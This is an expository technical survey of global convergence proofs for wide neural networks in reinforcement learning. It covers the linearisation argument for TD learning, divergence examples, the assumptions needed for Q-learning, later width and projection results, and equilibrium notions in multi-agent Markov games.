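# Global convergence of wide neural networks in reinforcement learning, for one agent and for several

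## Reinforcement learning, wide networks and games: the terms of the theorems

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns to act from rewards rather than labelled examples. In most current systems, a neural network learns which action to take, how much reward to expect, or both. Training can fail outright, partly because the target the network is trained towards depends on the network's own output. Since 2019, however, theorems have shown that several standard training methods reach a best solution from a random start if the network is wide enough. Researchers call this global convergence. Most of the theorems concern a single agent in an environment whose rules stay fixed, and the definition of a best solution varies among them.

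### One agent

A Markov decision process consists of states, actions, a probability P(s′|s,a) of each next state s′ after action a in state s, a reward r(s,a), and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for each step of delay. A policy π gives the probability π(a|s) of each action in each state. For example, suppose there are two states, L and R, and two actions, stay and switch. Staying in R gives a reward of 1, everything else gives 0, and γ is 0.9. An agent that stays in R forever receives a total discounted reward of 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + … = 10.

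The Q-function Q^π(s,a) is the expected discounted reward of an agent that takes action a in state s and follows π from then on. The value function V^π(s) is its average over the actions that π selects in s. Both come out of the Bellman operator, which turns any estimate Q into a new one:

(T^π Q)(s,a) = E[ r(s,a) + γ Q(s′,a′) ],

where a′ is the action that π selects in s′. Q^π is the only function that this operator leaves unchanged. For a policy that tosses a fair coin in both states, solving the equation gives V(L) = 2.25 and V(R) = 2.75. The Q-values are 2.475 for switching in L, 3.475 for staying in R, and 2.025 for the other two choices. The best policy switches in L and stays in R, and is worth 9 from L and 10 from R.

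Temporal-difference (TD) learning estimates Q^π from experience. After the agent has seen a state, an action, a reward and the next state and action, it changes the parameters θ of its estimate Q̂ by

θ ← θ − η · ( Q̂(s,a) − r − γ Q̂(s′,a′) ) · ∇Q̂(s,a),

where η is the step size and the bracket is the gap between the prediction and its target. If the agent keeps a plain table with every entry at zero and stays in R twice running, the target is 1 and the entry for staying in R rises from 0 to η. The target also contains Q̂, yet the update differentiates only the prediction, and for that reason the direction has the name semigradient. Settai, Kozuno and Ito (2026), in *On the Convergence of Semi-Gradient TD*, put it as a moving objective: with the target frozen, the step is ordinary regression, but the target shifts with every step, so the expected update need not be the gradient of any fixed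 function. With nothing fixed to descend, TD with a nonlinear estimate can diverge.

Policy gradient methods adjust the policy directly. If J(θ) is the expected discounted reward of the policy π_θ, then

∇J(θ) ∝ E[ Q^π(s,a) · ∇ log π_θ(a|s) ],

with the average running over the state-action pairs that the policy visits, later visits counting for less. A step in this direction makes actions with high Q-values more likely. The agent does not know Q^π, so actor-critic methods train two networks, an actor that represents the policy and a critic that estimates its Q-function, often by TD. Wang, Cai and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Policy Gradient Methods*, analysed this combination with wide networks on both sides.

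### Width and scale

The network in most of these theorems has one hidden layer. Cai, Yang and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Temporal-Difference and Q-Learning Provably Converge to Global Optima*, used

Q̂(x;W) = (1/√m) Σ b_r · max(0, W_r·x),

where the vector x encodes a state and an action, the sum runs over the m hidden units, and m is the width. Each b_r is a random sign that stays fixed. The weights W_r start as random Gaussian vectors, and only they train.

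The factor 1/√m tends to produce the linearised, or lazy, regime. At the start the random signs make the m terms largely cancel, but training can line them up. If every W_r moves a distance of order 1/√m in a suitable direction, each unit adds about 1/m to the output, and together they change it by an amount of order 1. Each unit therefore moves less in a wider network, and for most inputs it stays on the same side of zero as at initialisation. The network then acts as a linear model, (1/√m) Σ b_r · 1{W_r(0)·x > 0} · W_r·x, whose indicator 1{…} depends only on the initial weights W_r(0). The neural tangent kernel K(x,x′) = ∇Q̂(x)·∇Q̂(x′) describes how such a model learns. A TD step at x with gap δ changes the prediction at x′ by about −ηδK(x,x′), and K hardly changes. *On Lazy Training in Differentiable Programming* (2018), which introduced the word "lazy", traced the effect to scale: essentially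 any parametric model trains this way if its output is multiplied by a large enough factor and starts near zero. However, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) proved in *On the Feature Evolution of Temporal Difference Learning* that, for a specially built family of problems, one TD step on a finite network with the 1/√m factor still shifts the hidden features towards the signal in the target, and predicts better than a step on the output weights alone.

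In the mean-field regime the factor is 1/m, so the output is a plain average over units. Settai and colleagues write it as V(s) = ∫ φ(s;θ) ν(dθ), where φ is the output of one unit with parameters θ and ν is the distribution of those parameters across the layer. Each unit has an influence of only 1/m, so the output changes appreciably only if typical units move a distance that does not shrink with the width. The features therefore change, and training becomes the motion of ν. *Temporal-difference learning with nonlinear function approximation* (Agazzi and Lu, 2019) notes that a common random initialisation amounts to the 1/m average multiplied by √m, and that this multiplier makes training lazy. A very wide network does not have to train lazily, and according to *Six Lectures on Linearized Neural Networks* (2023), other infinite-width limits can outperform the lazy one. They are harder to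 control. Agazzi and Lu proved that lazy TD converges. For the mean-field case, they proved only that if training converges and the initial distribution is spread widely enough, the limit is the true value function.

### What "global" refers to

Authors use "global convergence" for convergence to at least four different end points: the minimum of the projected Bellman error, the true value function of a given policy, the optimal policy, and an equilibrium among several agents.

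The mean-squared projected Bellman error (MSPBE) is the target in Cai and colleagues' main theorem. It compares an estimate with its own Bellman update after projecting that update back onto a chosen class F of functions:

MSPBE(θ) = E[ ( Q̂ − Π_F T^π Q̂ )² ].

The projected error can be zero while the estimate is wrong. Suppose an agent evaluates the coin-tossing policy but can represent only functions that value R at exactly twice L. The estimate (1.05, 2.11) for L and R has the Bellman update (1.42, 1.92), and the nearest function in the class to that update is (1.05, 2.11) again. The projected error is therefore zero, its global minimum, although the true values are 2.25 and 2.75. Another function in the class, (1.55, 3.10), is closer to the true values. Cai and colleagues show that the distance from the minimiser to Q^π is at most 1/(1−γ) times the distance from Q^π to the class. That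 factor is 10 at γ = 0.9 and 100 at γ = 0.99. The minimiser equals Q^π when the class contains Q^π, so a theorem about the MSPBE applies to the true values only under an assumption about what the network can represent. Regularisation can also introduce error. The training process of Settai and colleagues converges to a single limit, but the noise and weight penalty that stabilise it also shift the learned values away from the true ones, by an amount that they bound.

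An exact value function may belong to a poor policy. An agent that knows the coin-tossing policy's values exactly but keeps tossing the coin earns 2.25 from L, where 9 is possible. To do better, it has to use the values to change its behaviour. In the two-state example one change is enough, because the action with the higher Q-value under coin-tossing is already the right one in both states. An agent can also reach the optimal policy with inaccurate values, as long as they rank the actions correctly. In larger problems evaluation and improvement alternate many times, and errors from one round carry over into the next. Q-learning aims at the optimal policy more directly, by replacing the average over the next action with a maximum. Cai and colleagues proved that the neural version solves the projected form of the resulting equation, under a condition on exploration that they describe as strong.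 If the optimal Q-function lies outside the class, the solution can rank two actions wrongly.

Later papers blur this distinction. Li and colleagues describe a 2020 theorem by Xu and Gu on neural Q-learning as a bound on the average squared value error, plus a projection error. *Bridging Neural Tangent Kernel Analysis and Reinforcement Learning for Deep Function Approximation* (2026) describes the same theorem as proving that deep Q-learning "finds the optimal policy". The first description is more careful, because the agent may still choose the wrong action if the projection error does not vanish.

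Reaching a stationary point, where the expected update is zero or no permitted small change helps to first order, is generally a weaker result than reaching any of these targets. Let every episode of the two-state problem begin in L, and take the policy that always stays in L and would always switch out of R. Switching slightly more often in L gains nothing, because the agent would leave R at once without reward, and staying slightly more often in R gains nothing, because the agent never gets there. The gradient and the reward are therefore both zero, although the best policy earns 9. This stationary point disappears if some episodes begin in R, which is why many theorems assume that training data cover the states a good policy would visit. Wang and colleagues prove that ordinary neural policy gradient converges to a stationary point, and in a separate theorem they give conditions under which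 such a point is nearly optimal. They also prove that natural policy gradient, which rescales each step by the policy's sensitivity to its parameters, converges to the optimal policy.

### Several agents

A Markov game extends the Markov decision process to several agents. In each state, all agents act at once, and their joint action determines the next state and a separate reward for each agent. An agent faces an ordinary Markov decision process if the others keep their policies fixed, but if the others are learning, its rewards and transitions change over time. Mao and Başar (2021), in *Provably Efficient Reinforcement Learning in Decentralized General-Sum Markov Games*, point out that information an agent gathered earlier may then be out of date, which rules out many single-agent methods.

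These games fall into classes according to their reward structure. In a cooperative game, all agents receive the same reward. In a two-player zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. General-sum games place no restriction on the rewards. Markov potential games are a class of general-sum games that includes the cooperative ones. They have a function Φ, common to all agents, such that when a single agent switches policy, its own value and Φ change by the same amount.

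With several agents, there is usually no policy that is best for everyone, so the goal in these theorems is an equilibrium. An agent's best response is a policy that earns it the most, given the others' policies. In a Nash equilibrium, every agent plays a best response. Mao and Başar illustrate this with the Hawk-Dove game, which has no states. The row player's payoff comes first.

| | b₁ | b₂ |
|---|---|---|
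| **a₁** | 4, 4 | 1, 5 |
| **a₂** | 5, 1 | 0, 0 |

The game has three Nash equilibria: (a₁,b₂), (a₂,b₁), and the one in which each player chooses an action by tossing a fair coin. Their payoffs are (1,5), (5,1) and (2.5,2.5), respectively. The outcome with the highest total payoff, (a₁,b₁), is not an equilibrium, because either player can raise their own payoff from 4 to 5 by switching actions while the other does not.

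A coarse correlated equilibrium allows the agents to coordinate through a shared random signal. It is a distribution over joint actions from which no agent gains by deciding in advance to ignore the signal and play something else. In Hawk-Dove, one example gives probability 1/3 to each of (a₁,b₁), (a₁,b₂) and (a₂,b₁). Each player earns 3.33 on average, and the row player would earn 3 by always playing a₁ and 3.33 by always playing a₂, so neither switch is a gain. Every Nash equilibrium is also a coarse correlated equilibrium, but the converse is false. If both players in this example keep their individual frequencies of 2/3 and 1/3 but draw their actions independently, the row player earns 3.11 and would gain 0.22 by switching to a₂, so the independent strategies are not a Nash equilibrium. *Optimistic Policy Gradient in Multi-Player Markov Games with a Single Controller* (Anagnostides, Panageas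 and colleagues, 2023) recalls that in two-player zero-sum Markov games, the individual parts of a coarse correlated equilibrium do form a Nash equilibrium. The distinction matters in practice because coarse correlated equilibria are tractable to compute in general-sum games, whereas Nash equilibria are not in the worst case.

For two-player zero-sum games the Nash gap measures the distance from equilibrium. If the first player's parameters θ minimise a payoff L and the second player's parameters φ maximise it, the gap is

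max over φ′ of L(θ,φ′) − min over θ′ of L(θ′,φ),

which equals the sum of what the two players could gain by best responses. In matching pennies one player wins 1 if two coins match and loses 1 if they differ. Let one player show heads 60% of the time and the other 50%. The expected payoff is 0, exactly its equilibrium value, yet the gap is 0.2, because the second player could exploit the bias. A payoff that has settled at the right number is thus no evidence of equilibrium. With more agents, conventions vary. *Representation Learning for General-sum Low-rank Markov Games* (2022) uses the largest gain open to any agent, while *Incentivize without Bonus* (2025) uses the average, so that an average gap of ε among N agents still permits one of them a gain of Nε.

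*Global Convergence of Multi-Agent Policy Gradient in Markov Potential Games* (Leonardos, Overman and colleagues, 2021) uses "global" in this fourth sense, meaning that independent learners reach a policy close to some Nash equilibrium. Such an equilibrium can be far from the best joint outcome even when all agents have the same interests. In the two-state problem, suppose one agent chooses in L and another in R, both receive the same reward, and play begins in L. Staying in L and switching out of R is then a Nash equilibrium worth 0, since neither agent can gain by changing its choice alone. When one agent controlled both states, the same behaviour was only a stationary point. *Convex Markov Games and Beyond* (2026) proves that, in a broad class of games, the Nash equilibria are exactly the first-order stationary points of the joint policy. The ambiguity matters less in zero-sum games, because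 all their Nash equilibria have the same value.

A typical single-agent proof uses width to keep the network close to a linear model. It then uses either the fixed Bellman operator to show that the updates move towards one solution or, for policies, gradient dominance, which means that a nearly stationary policy is nearly optimal. Each step becomes harder when other agents also learn. The Bellman operator that an agent faces changes whenever another agent's policy does. Leonardos and colleagues show that, in potential games, gradient dominance holds for each agent separately but not for the group. The width argument requires the parameters to stay near their starting point, but two networks that train against each other may circle or drift. In *Solving Neural Min-Max Games*, Patel and Vlatakis-Gkaragkounis (2025) had to bound the length of the parameters' path to prove convergence to equilibrium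 for two-layer networks. The question is which parts of the single-agent proof still hold when other agents learn, in which class of games, and whether they then establish convergence to an optimum, an equilibrium or only a stationary point.

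## The linearisation proof for temporal-difference learning

TD learning can diverge because the estimate is nonlinear or, independently, because the training data come from the wrong distribution over states. A convergence proof for neural networks has to deal with both problems.

### Two ways to diverge

*An Analysis of Temporal-Difference Learning with Function Approximation* (Tsitsiklis and Van Roy, 1997) gives the standard example of divergence with a nonlinear estimate. Three states form a ring. At each step the environment stays in its current state or moves to the next, each with probability 1/2. Every reward is zero, so the true value of every state is zero, and an agent with a table of three entries would learn this easily. The example instead uses a single parameter θ to estimate all three values. As θ increases, the vector of values V(θ) spirals slowly outwards around the origin,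 in the plane where the values sum to zero. Agazzi and Lu ran the example with γ = 0.9 and a spiral that turns by 0.866 radians and grows by 1% per unit of θ, or about 7.5% per full turn.

The Bellman operator shrinks any vector in this plane to 0.45 of its length and turns it by 60 degrees, in the same direction as the spiral. The target is thus closer to the truth than the estimate is. But TD can move the estimate only along the curve, and from there the target lies ahead. If the estimate has length ℓ, the target lies 0.390ℓ to the side and 0.775ℓ inwards, so the average update changes θ at a rate proportional to

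(0.866 × 0.390 − 0.01 × 0.775) ℓ² ≈ 0.33 ℓ².

The inward pull has little effect on θ because the curve runs almost at right angles to it. The rate of change of θ is positive everywhere on the spiral, so θ keeps growing and the estimate moves away from zero without limit. A smaller step size only slows this down.

Tsitsiklis and Van Roy called the example somewhat contrived and left open whether neural networks could behave this way. In *Geometric Insights into the Convergence of Nonlinear TD Learning*, Brandfonbrener and Bruna (2019) extended it to most environments that are not reversible. For each one, they constructed an estimate with which TD diverges from every starting point. (A Markov chain is reversible if it looks statistically the same when run backwards.) These estimates are as artificial as the spiral, but they show that a convergence theorem must assume something about the network,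 the environment or both.

Divergence from the wrong data does not require a nonlinear estimate. Suppose an agent values one state at w and another at 2w, the first state always leads to the second, and all rewards are zero. The correct answer is w = 0. If the agent updates only at the first state, the TD step is

w ← w + η(γ · 2w − w) = w(1 + η(2γ − 1)),

and w grows without limit whenever γ is above 1/2. With γ = 0.9 and η = 0.1, each step multiplies w by 1.08, and a hundred steps multiply it by about 2,200. Raising w to meet the target raises the target by twice as much.

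Updates at the second state correct this. If that state leads back to the first, an update there multiplies w by 1 − η(4 − 2γ). Over one visit to each state, w changes by about −η(5 − 4γ)w, so it shrinks for every γ below 1. Tsitsiklis and Van Roy proved the general result that TD with a linear estimate converges with probability one if the data are on-policy, meaning that the agent samples states as often as the policy visits them. They also proved that for any sampling distribution fixed in advance, there is an environment and a linear estimate for which TD diverges.

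By 2019, unmodified TD was known to converge for linear estimates with on-policy data. In reversible environments, its averaged dynamics were also known to converge for any differentiable estimate, though possibly only to a local minimum. Neither result covered neural networks in ordinary, non-reversible environments. Cai and colleagues still required on-policy data, and made the network wide enough to be nearly linear.

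### The algorithm and its linear approximation

Their network is the ReLU network of the previous section, with state-action inputs x of length 1. Each iteration starts with a draw of a pair x, a reward r and the next pair x′ from the stationary distribution μ, which consists of the long-run frequencies under the policy. The algorithm takes an ordinary TD step. If the new weights W lie outside the ball

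S_B = { W : ‖W − W(0)‖ ≤ B },

it replaces them with the nearest point of the ball. It also keeps a running average of the weights, and its output is the network with the averaged weights. Practitioners do not normally use the projection, and because of the averaging the theorem does not establish last-iterate convergence. The main theorem also treats the draws as independent, although an appendix covers consecutive steps of one trajectory.

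The radius B limits the combined movement of all hidden units, so the typical unit moves at most about B/√m. With B = 1 and m = 10⁸ this is 0.0001, while the weight vectors start with a length of about 1. The radius also limits what the network can learn. The gradient of the output with respect to W has length at most 1, so no prediction can differ from its initial value by more than B.

The proof compares the network Q̂(x;W) with its linear model from the previous section, written Q̂₀(x;W). The two differ only through units that have switched on or off since initialisation. A unit can switch at input x only if W_r(0)·x was smaller in size than the distance that W_r has moved, and each switched unit contributes at most 2‖W_r − W_r(0)‖/√m to the difference. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared difference is at most 4B² times the fraction of units that have switched. Units move about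 B/√m, so the fraction that started close enough to zero to switch is of order B/√m as well. Cai and colleagues obtain

E[ (Q̂(x;W) − Q̂₀(x;W))² ] ≤ 4c₁B³m^(−1/2),

where c₁ depends on the distribution of the data but not on the width.

This step assumes that, for x drawn from μ, the probability of lying within a distance τ of any given hyperplane through the origin is at most a constant times τ. This holds if μ has a bounded density over the unit sphere. However, the assumption excludes every environment with finitely many states and actions, since some hyperplane through the origin passes through a point of positive probability. The theorem therefore does not cover the two-state problem of the previous section, even though that problem is easy. The version for deeper networks, in an appendix, drops the assumption but has a slower rate in the width.

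### Contraction, monotonicity and descent

For the linear model there is a definite point to converge to. Write ‖f‖ for the root mean square of a function f under μ. The Bellman operator brings any two functions closer together in this norm:

‖T^π Q₁ − T^π Q₂‖ ≤ γ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖.

T^π is a contraction because it replaces the difference between two functions at x with γ times the average of that difference over x′. Averaging cannot increase a mean square, and under on-policy sampling x′ has the same distribution as x. The functions Q̂₀(·;W) with W in the ball form the convex set F from the previous section, and projection onto a convex set never increases the distance between two points. The projected operator Π_F T^π is therefore also a contraction and has exactly one fixed point, Q̂₀(·;W*), where the projected Bellman error is zero.

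This fixed point is the theorem's "global optimum". It is optimal with respect to the class F, which depends on B and the random initial weights. Two runs with different random seeds generally have different targets, unless Q^π belongs to both classes.

The next step is to show that TD moves the weights towards W*. Let e(x) = Q̂₀(x;W) − Q̂₀(x;W*) be the current error relative to the target, and let ḡ₀(W) be the expected semigradient of the linear model. Its features do not change, so

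(ḡ₀(W) − ḡ₀(W*)) · (W − W*) = E[e(x)²] − γE[e(x)e(x′)] ≥ (1−γ)E[e(x)²].

The inequality follows from Cauchy–Schwarz and, again, from the fact that x and x′ have the same distribution. Cai and colleagues call this property one-point monotonicity because it compares every W with the single point W*. It replaces the convexity used in ordinary optimisation. The update need not be the gradient of any function, but on average it reduces the distance to W*. In the example with values w and 2w, sampling only the first state turns the middle expression into w² − 2γw², which is negative for γ above 1/2, so the weights move away from the solution.

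The descent lemma puts these pieces together. Let G be the distance between the expected semigradients of the network and of the linear model, which is of order B^(3/2)m^(−1/4). Then one expected update satisfies

‖W(t+1) − W*‖² ≤ ‖W(t) − W*‖² − (2η(1−γ) − 8η²)E[e²] + 2η²G² + 2ηBG.

W* lies in the ball, so projecting onto the ball cannot increase the distance to W*. The projection also keeps every iterate in the region where the linear approximation is accurate. With η = (1−γ)/8, the coefficient of E[e²] is (1−γ)²/8. Summing the inequality over T iterations cancels the intermediate distances. The initial squared distance is at most B², so the average of E[e²] is at most 8B²/((1−γ)²T) plus terms that vanish as the width grows. Because the linear model is linear in W, its mean squared error at the averaged weights is at most the average of its mean squared errors at the iterates. Going from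 the linear model back to the network doubles the bound.

### The rates and their size

With expected updates, which require the exact average semigradient at every step, the result of Cai and colleagues is

E[ (Q̂_out − Q̂₀(·;W*))² ] ≤ 16B²/((1−γ)²T) + O(B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4)).

With sampled updates and a step size equal to the smaller of 1/√T and (1−γ)/8, the first term becomes 16(B² + σ²)/((1−γ)²√T), where σ² bounds the variance of a single semigradient. The width terms keep the same order. The m^(−1/4) term, which dominates in wide networks, comes from the product BG in the descent lemma.

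A further bound concerns the true Q-function. For sampled updates,

E[ (Q̂_out − Q^π)² ] ≤ 32(B² + σ²)/((1−γ)²√T) + 2E[ (Π_F Q^π − Q^π)² ]/(1−γ)² + O(B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4)).

The middle term comes from the distance between Q^π and the class, as in the previous section, and more training does not reduce it.

The proof gives σ² ≤ 12 + 12B² + 3r̄², where r̄ is the largest possible reward, so σ² is at most 27 when B and r̄ are both 1. The table shows the bounds for B = 1, γ = 0.9, a million iterations and a hundred million hidden units. C₁ and C₂ are the unknown constants in the width terms.

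| Source of error | Formula | Value |
|---|---|---|
| Finite training, expected updates | 16B²/((1−γ)²T) | 0.0016 |
| Finite training, sampled updates | 16(B²+σ²)/((1−γ)²√T) | 1.6(1+σ²), at most 44.8 |
| Finite width | C₁B³m^(−1/2) + C₂B^(5/2)m^(−1/4) | 0.0001C₁ + 0.01C₂ |
| Finite training, sampled updates, distance to Q^π | 32(B²+σ²)/((1−γ)²√T) | 3.2(1+σ²), at most 89.6 |
| Limits of the class, distance to Q^π | 2E[(Π_F Q^π − Q^π)²]/(1−γ)² | 200 × the mean squared distance from Q^π to F |

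The figure of 44.8 for sampled updates carries no information. Both functions stay within B = 1 of the same initial function, so their squared difference can never exceed 4. The theorem as stated is looser than its proof, however. The factor 1/(1−γ)² covers short runs, and once T exceeds (8/(1−γ))², here 6,400, the intermediate steps give

2(B² + σ²)/(2(1−γ)√T − 8),

which is 0.29. A training error of 0.01 would take about 800 million samples by the same formula.

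The width terms are harder to judge. C₂ is probably not small, because dividing by the coefficient of E[e²] gives it a factor of 40 for expected updates and about 21 for sampled ones. Reducing the m^(−1/4) term tenfold takes 10,000 times as many units. Setting B = 1 also keeps the width terms small, but it requires every prediction to stay within 1 of its random initial value, while true values can reach 10 with rewards of up to 1 and γ = 0.9. Raising B to 10 multiplies the two width terms by 1,000 and about 316. The theorem establishes that the error goes to zero as training and width increase together, but its constants don't show how wide a practical network should be. Later proofs improve both the rates and the required widths.

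### The same proof in function space

The argument is shorter if it follows the predictions instead of the weights. Suppose there are finitely many state-action pairs, and let Q be the vector of predictions. Let P be the matrix of transition probabilities between pairs under the policy, and D the diagonal matrix of the frequencies with which the agent samples them. With very small steps, the weights move at the rate JᵀD(r + γPQ − Q), where J is the matrix of gradients of the predictions. The predictions then move at J times this rate. Since JJᵀ is the neural tangent kernel K,

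dQ/dt = KD(r + γPQ − Q).

In the lazy regime K barely changes, so this is a linear differential equation. For an infinitely wide network of the kind Cai and colleagues analyse, two inputs at an angle φ have K(x,x′) = cos φ · (π − φ)/(2π). This is 1/2 for identical inputs, 1/6 at 60 degrees and 0 at 90 degrees, so a TD step at one input changes the prediction 60 degrees away a third as much as it changes the prediction at that input.

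Let e = Q − Q^π. Because r = Q^π − γPQ^π, the equation becomes de/dt = −KD(I − γP)e. To prove stability, assume that K is fixed and invertible, and measure the error by U = eᵀK⁻¹e. The kernel cancels in the derivative:

dU/dt = −2eᵀD(I − γP)e.

If D is the on-policy distribution, one step of the policy leaves it unchanged. The mean square of Pe under D is then at most that of e, and Cauchy–Schwarz gives eᵀDPe ≤ eᵀDe. Therefore

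dU/dt ≤ −2(1−γ)eᵀDe,

which is negative unless the error is zero, and Q converges to Q^π exponentially fast. U has a simple meaning: it is the squared length of the smallest weight change that would produce the error e in the linear model. The function-space proof and the descent lemma therefore track essentially the same quantity. If K is not invertible, there are errors that no weight change can remove, and the limit is again a projected solution.

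This argument fails for the spiral because the kernel does not stay fixed. The spiral has only one parameter, so K has rank one and the estimate can move only along the tangent to the curve. If the tangent direction stayed fixed from any moment on, TD would converge to a point on that tangent line. But the direction turns as the estimate moves, and the new tangent leads further out.

### Two concurrent proofs

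In 2019, at the same time as Cai and colleagues published their argument, Agazzi and Lu published the function-space argument for any model that depends smoothly enough on its parameters. They multiply the model's output by a factor α, which keeps the parameters within a distance of order 1/α of their starting point. If the model starts near zero and α exceeds an explicit threshold, the squared error in the norm above falls at least as fast as exp(−(1−γ)t/(2κ²)), where κ relates that norm to the root mean square error. This rate is a quarter of the rate for a fixed kernel, which allows for the small changes in K. The threshold grows at least as fast as 1/(1−γ)². The theorem requires finitely many states and at least as many parameters as states, which Agazzi and Lu call unrealistic for applications such as the Go-playing program AlphaGo.

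They prove convergence to a local solution when there are fewer parameters than states. They tested this on a shifted version of the spiral whose initial output is zero. TD diverged at α = 1 but converged at α = 100, because the enlarged curve is almost straight near its starting point. Even so, for the ideal spiral described above in the limit of large α, the solution on the tangent line is 12% further from the true values than the initial estimate was. Linearisation can guarantee convergence, but an accurate solution also requires features that can represent the true values.

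Brandfonbrener and Bruna did not linearise at all. They asked how well-behaved a kernel has to be if it is free to change during training. Split the matrix A = D(I − γP) into its symmetric part S and its antisymmetric part R, which is responsible for rotation like that in the spiral example. Their reversibility coefficient is the smallest value of

(‖Sv‖² + ‖Av‖²)/‖Rv‖²

over all vectors v. If the condition number of K, the ratio of its largest to its smallest eigenvalue, stays below this coefficient throughout training, TD converges to the true value function from any start. In a reversible environment R is zero and the coefficient is infinite. For the three-state ring at γ = 0.9 it is about 8.9. The spiral's kernel has rank one and so an infinite condition number, far outside the condition. The theorem allows features to change, but few networks will satisfy it, since the condition number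 has to be small at every parameter setting and there must again be at least as many parameters as states.

Brandfonbrener and Bruna also prove a result for ReLU networks of any depth and width, which bears on the question that Tsitsiklis and Van Roy left open. Multiplying all the weights of such a network by a constant multiplies its output by a power of that constant. The network can therefore always move its output straight towards or away from zero, which the spiral can barely do. They use this property to prove that the root mean square of the estimate keeps returning to a level no higher than that of the rewards divided by 1−γ, so the estimate cannot grow steadily to infinity as it does on the spiral. But it may still oscillate or settle on wrong values, and even the zero function satisfies the bound.

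In experiments on the spiral, adding enough reverse transitions to the ring made TD converge. TD also converged in the original ring when the target used three steps of reward instead of one. Three applications of the Bellman operator turn the target by 180 degrees, so it no longer lies ahead on the curve.

### Why Q-learning needs a stronger assumption

Every proof above of convergence to a fixed target relies on the pair in the target having the same distribution as the pair that the agent updates. This does not hold for Q-learning, because the agent collects data with an exploration policy but its target contains the maximum of Q̂(s′,a′) over the next action a′. The exploration policy may rarely take the greedy action, so the average error over the data can be small while the error in the target is large. The example with values w and 2w has the same problem, since the agent never corrects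 the prediction that it uses as its target.

Cai and colleagues exclude this possibility with their Assumption 6.1. For some ν > 0 and any two functions Q₁ and Q₂ in the class F, it requires

E[ (Q₁(s,a) − Q₂(s,a))² ] ≥ (γ+ν)² · E[ (max_a Q₁(s,a) − max_a Q₂(s,a))² ],

where both averages run over the data of the exploration policy. The projected operator is then a contraction with factor γ/(γ+ν), and one-point monotonicity holds with ν/(γ+ν) in place of 1−γ. The rest of the proof goes through as before, and the error is of order B²T^(−1/2) + B³m^(−1/2) + B^(5/2)m^(−1/4). The hidden constants grow as ν shrinks. At γ = 0.9 and ν = 0.01, for example, the monotonicity constant is 0.011, against 0.1 for TD.

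A simple case shows how demanding the assumption is. Suppose Q₁ and Q₂ differ only in the value of one action, by 1 in every state, and that action is greedy under both. The left side is then the frequency with which the exploration policy chooses that action, and the average on the right is 1, so the policy must choose it more than γ² of the time, which is 81% at γ = 0.9. If the class is flexible enough to change any action's value in this way, the policy must choose every action that often, which is impossible at γ = 0.9 with two or more actions. With k actions, such a class can satisfy the assumption only if γ is below 1/√k, or about 0.71 for two actions and 0.5 for four.

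At the discount factors that practitioners use, the assumption thus requires a class in which the values of different actions cannot vary independently. This conflicts with the purpose of a wide network, because a larger B and more hidden units bring the class closer to the optimal Q-function but also add pairs of functions for which the inequality can fail. Cai and colleagues say they know of no weaker assumption, even for Q-learning with linear estimates.

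They also treat soft Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with a smooth version, under a matching assumption and with the same rate. Its expected update is equivalent to a policy gradient step combined with a value-learning step, and from this they infer convergence for a variant of actor-critic learning. This inference has a gap, because the equivalence holds when the agent explores with its current policy, which changes at every step, whereas the theorem for soft Q-learning takes its data from a fixed exploration policy. Minimax Q-learning, which replaces the maximum with the value of a two-player game, has the same mismatch between the data and the target.

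## Later proofs for value learning: width, projection, depth and correlated data

Cai and colleagues' 2019 theorem covers a network with one hidden layer that learns from independent samples and projects its weights onto a ball after every step. The required width is very large, and the error falls only as 1/√T. Later proofs relax each of these conditions, but none relaxes all of them. Nearly all of these proofs still rely on a wide network staying close to a linear model.

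### Projection and width

Cai and colleagues' projection limits the combined movement of all hidden units. In *Sample Complexity and Overparameterization Bounds for Temporal Difference Learning*, Cayci, Satpathi and colleagues (2021) analysed two alternatives for the same kind of ReLU network, again with independent samples. Max-norm regularisation keeps each unit separately within R/√m of its starting point. The other method uses no projection and stops after a set number of steps.

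Both theorems assume that the true value function has the form

V(x) = E[ v(w)·x · 1{w·x ≥ 0} ],

where w is a standard Gaussian vector and the length of v(w) never exceeds a constant ν. This is the output of an infinitely wide linear model in which a unit that starts at w moves by v(w)/√m, up to a sign. The constant ν therefore measures how far the units have to move. Functions of this form can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set of inputs, but ν may have to be large. If R exceeds ν, the max-norm ball contains weights that represent V, and no approximation error remains in the bound.

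The separate limits also reduce the required width. At any input, only about R√m of the m units start close enough to the switching point to switch on or off. Each of these adds at most about (R+ν)/m to the linearisation error in the descent inequality, so together they add at most about R(R+ν)/√m. The corresponding term in the original proof fell only as m^(−1/4). The argument relies on the randomness of the initial weights instead of Cai and colleagues' assumption that the data are spread out, so it covers environments with finitely many states, such as the two-state problem.

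Cayci and colleagues give explicit constants for their error bound, part of which more training cannot remove. With ν = 1, R = 2, γ = 0.9, ten input dimensions and 95% confidence, reducing that part to 0.3 takes about 7 billion hidden units. The true values cannot exceed 0.5 when ν = 1, so a network that always outputs zero would do almost as well as this guarantee.

Without a projection, the argument could become circular, because the linear approximation is accurate only while the weights stay near their starting values, and they stay there only if the errors remain small. Cayci and colleagues consider the first time any unit moves further than λ/√m from its starting value, for a suitable λ. Until then, the descent inequality holds and limits the total error so far. That total, together with the sampling noise, limits how far any unit can have moved. If the steps are small enough, this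 limit is below λ/√m with high probability, so no unit moves that far before training stops. The guarantee covers only that training period, and a longer run needs a wider network. For the same ν, γ and input dimension, the theorem requires about 2 × 10²⁰ units and 4 × 10¹³ samples to guarantee an error of 0.4 with only 80% confidence.

*A Robust Õ(1/√T) Rate for Unprojected TD Learning with Linear Function Approximation* (2025) proves that TD with a linear estimate converges at a rate of 1/√T, up to logarithmic factors, without the projection. The difficulty for neural networks thus comes from keeping the linear approximation of the network accurate.

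### Depth and data from one trajectory

An agent normally learns from consecutive steps of one trajectory, so its samples are correlated. *A Finite-Time Analysis of Q-Learning with Neural Network Function Approximation* (Xu and Gu, 2019) proves a convergence rate of 1/√T for Q-learning with such data and a ReLU network of any depth. The algorithm still projects the weights of each layer, and the agent collects its data with a fixed exploration policy.

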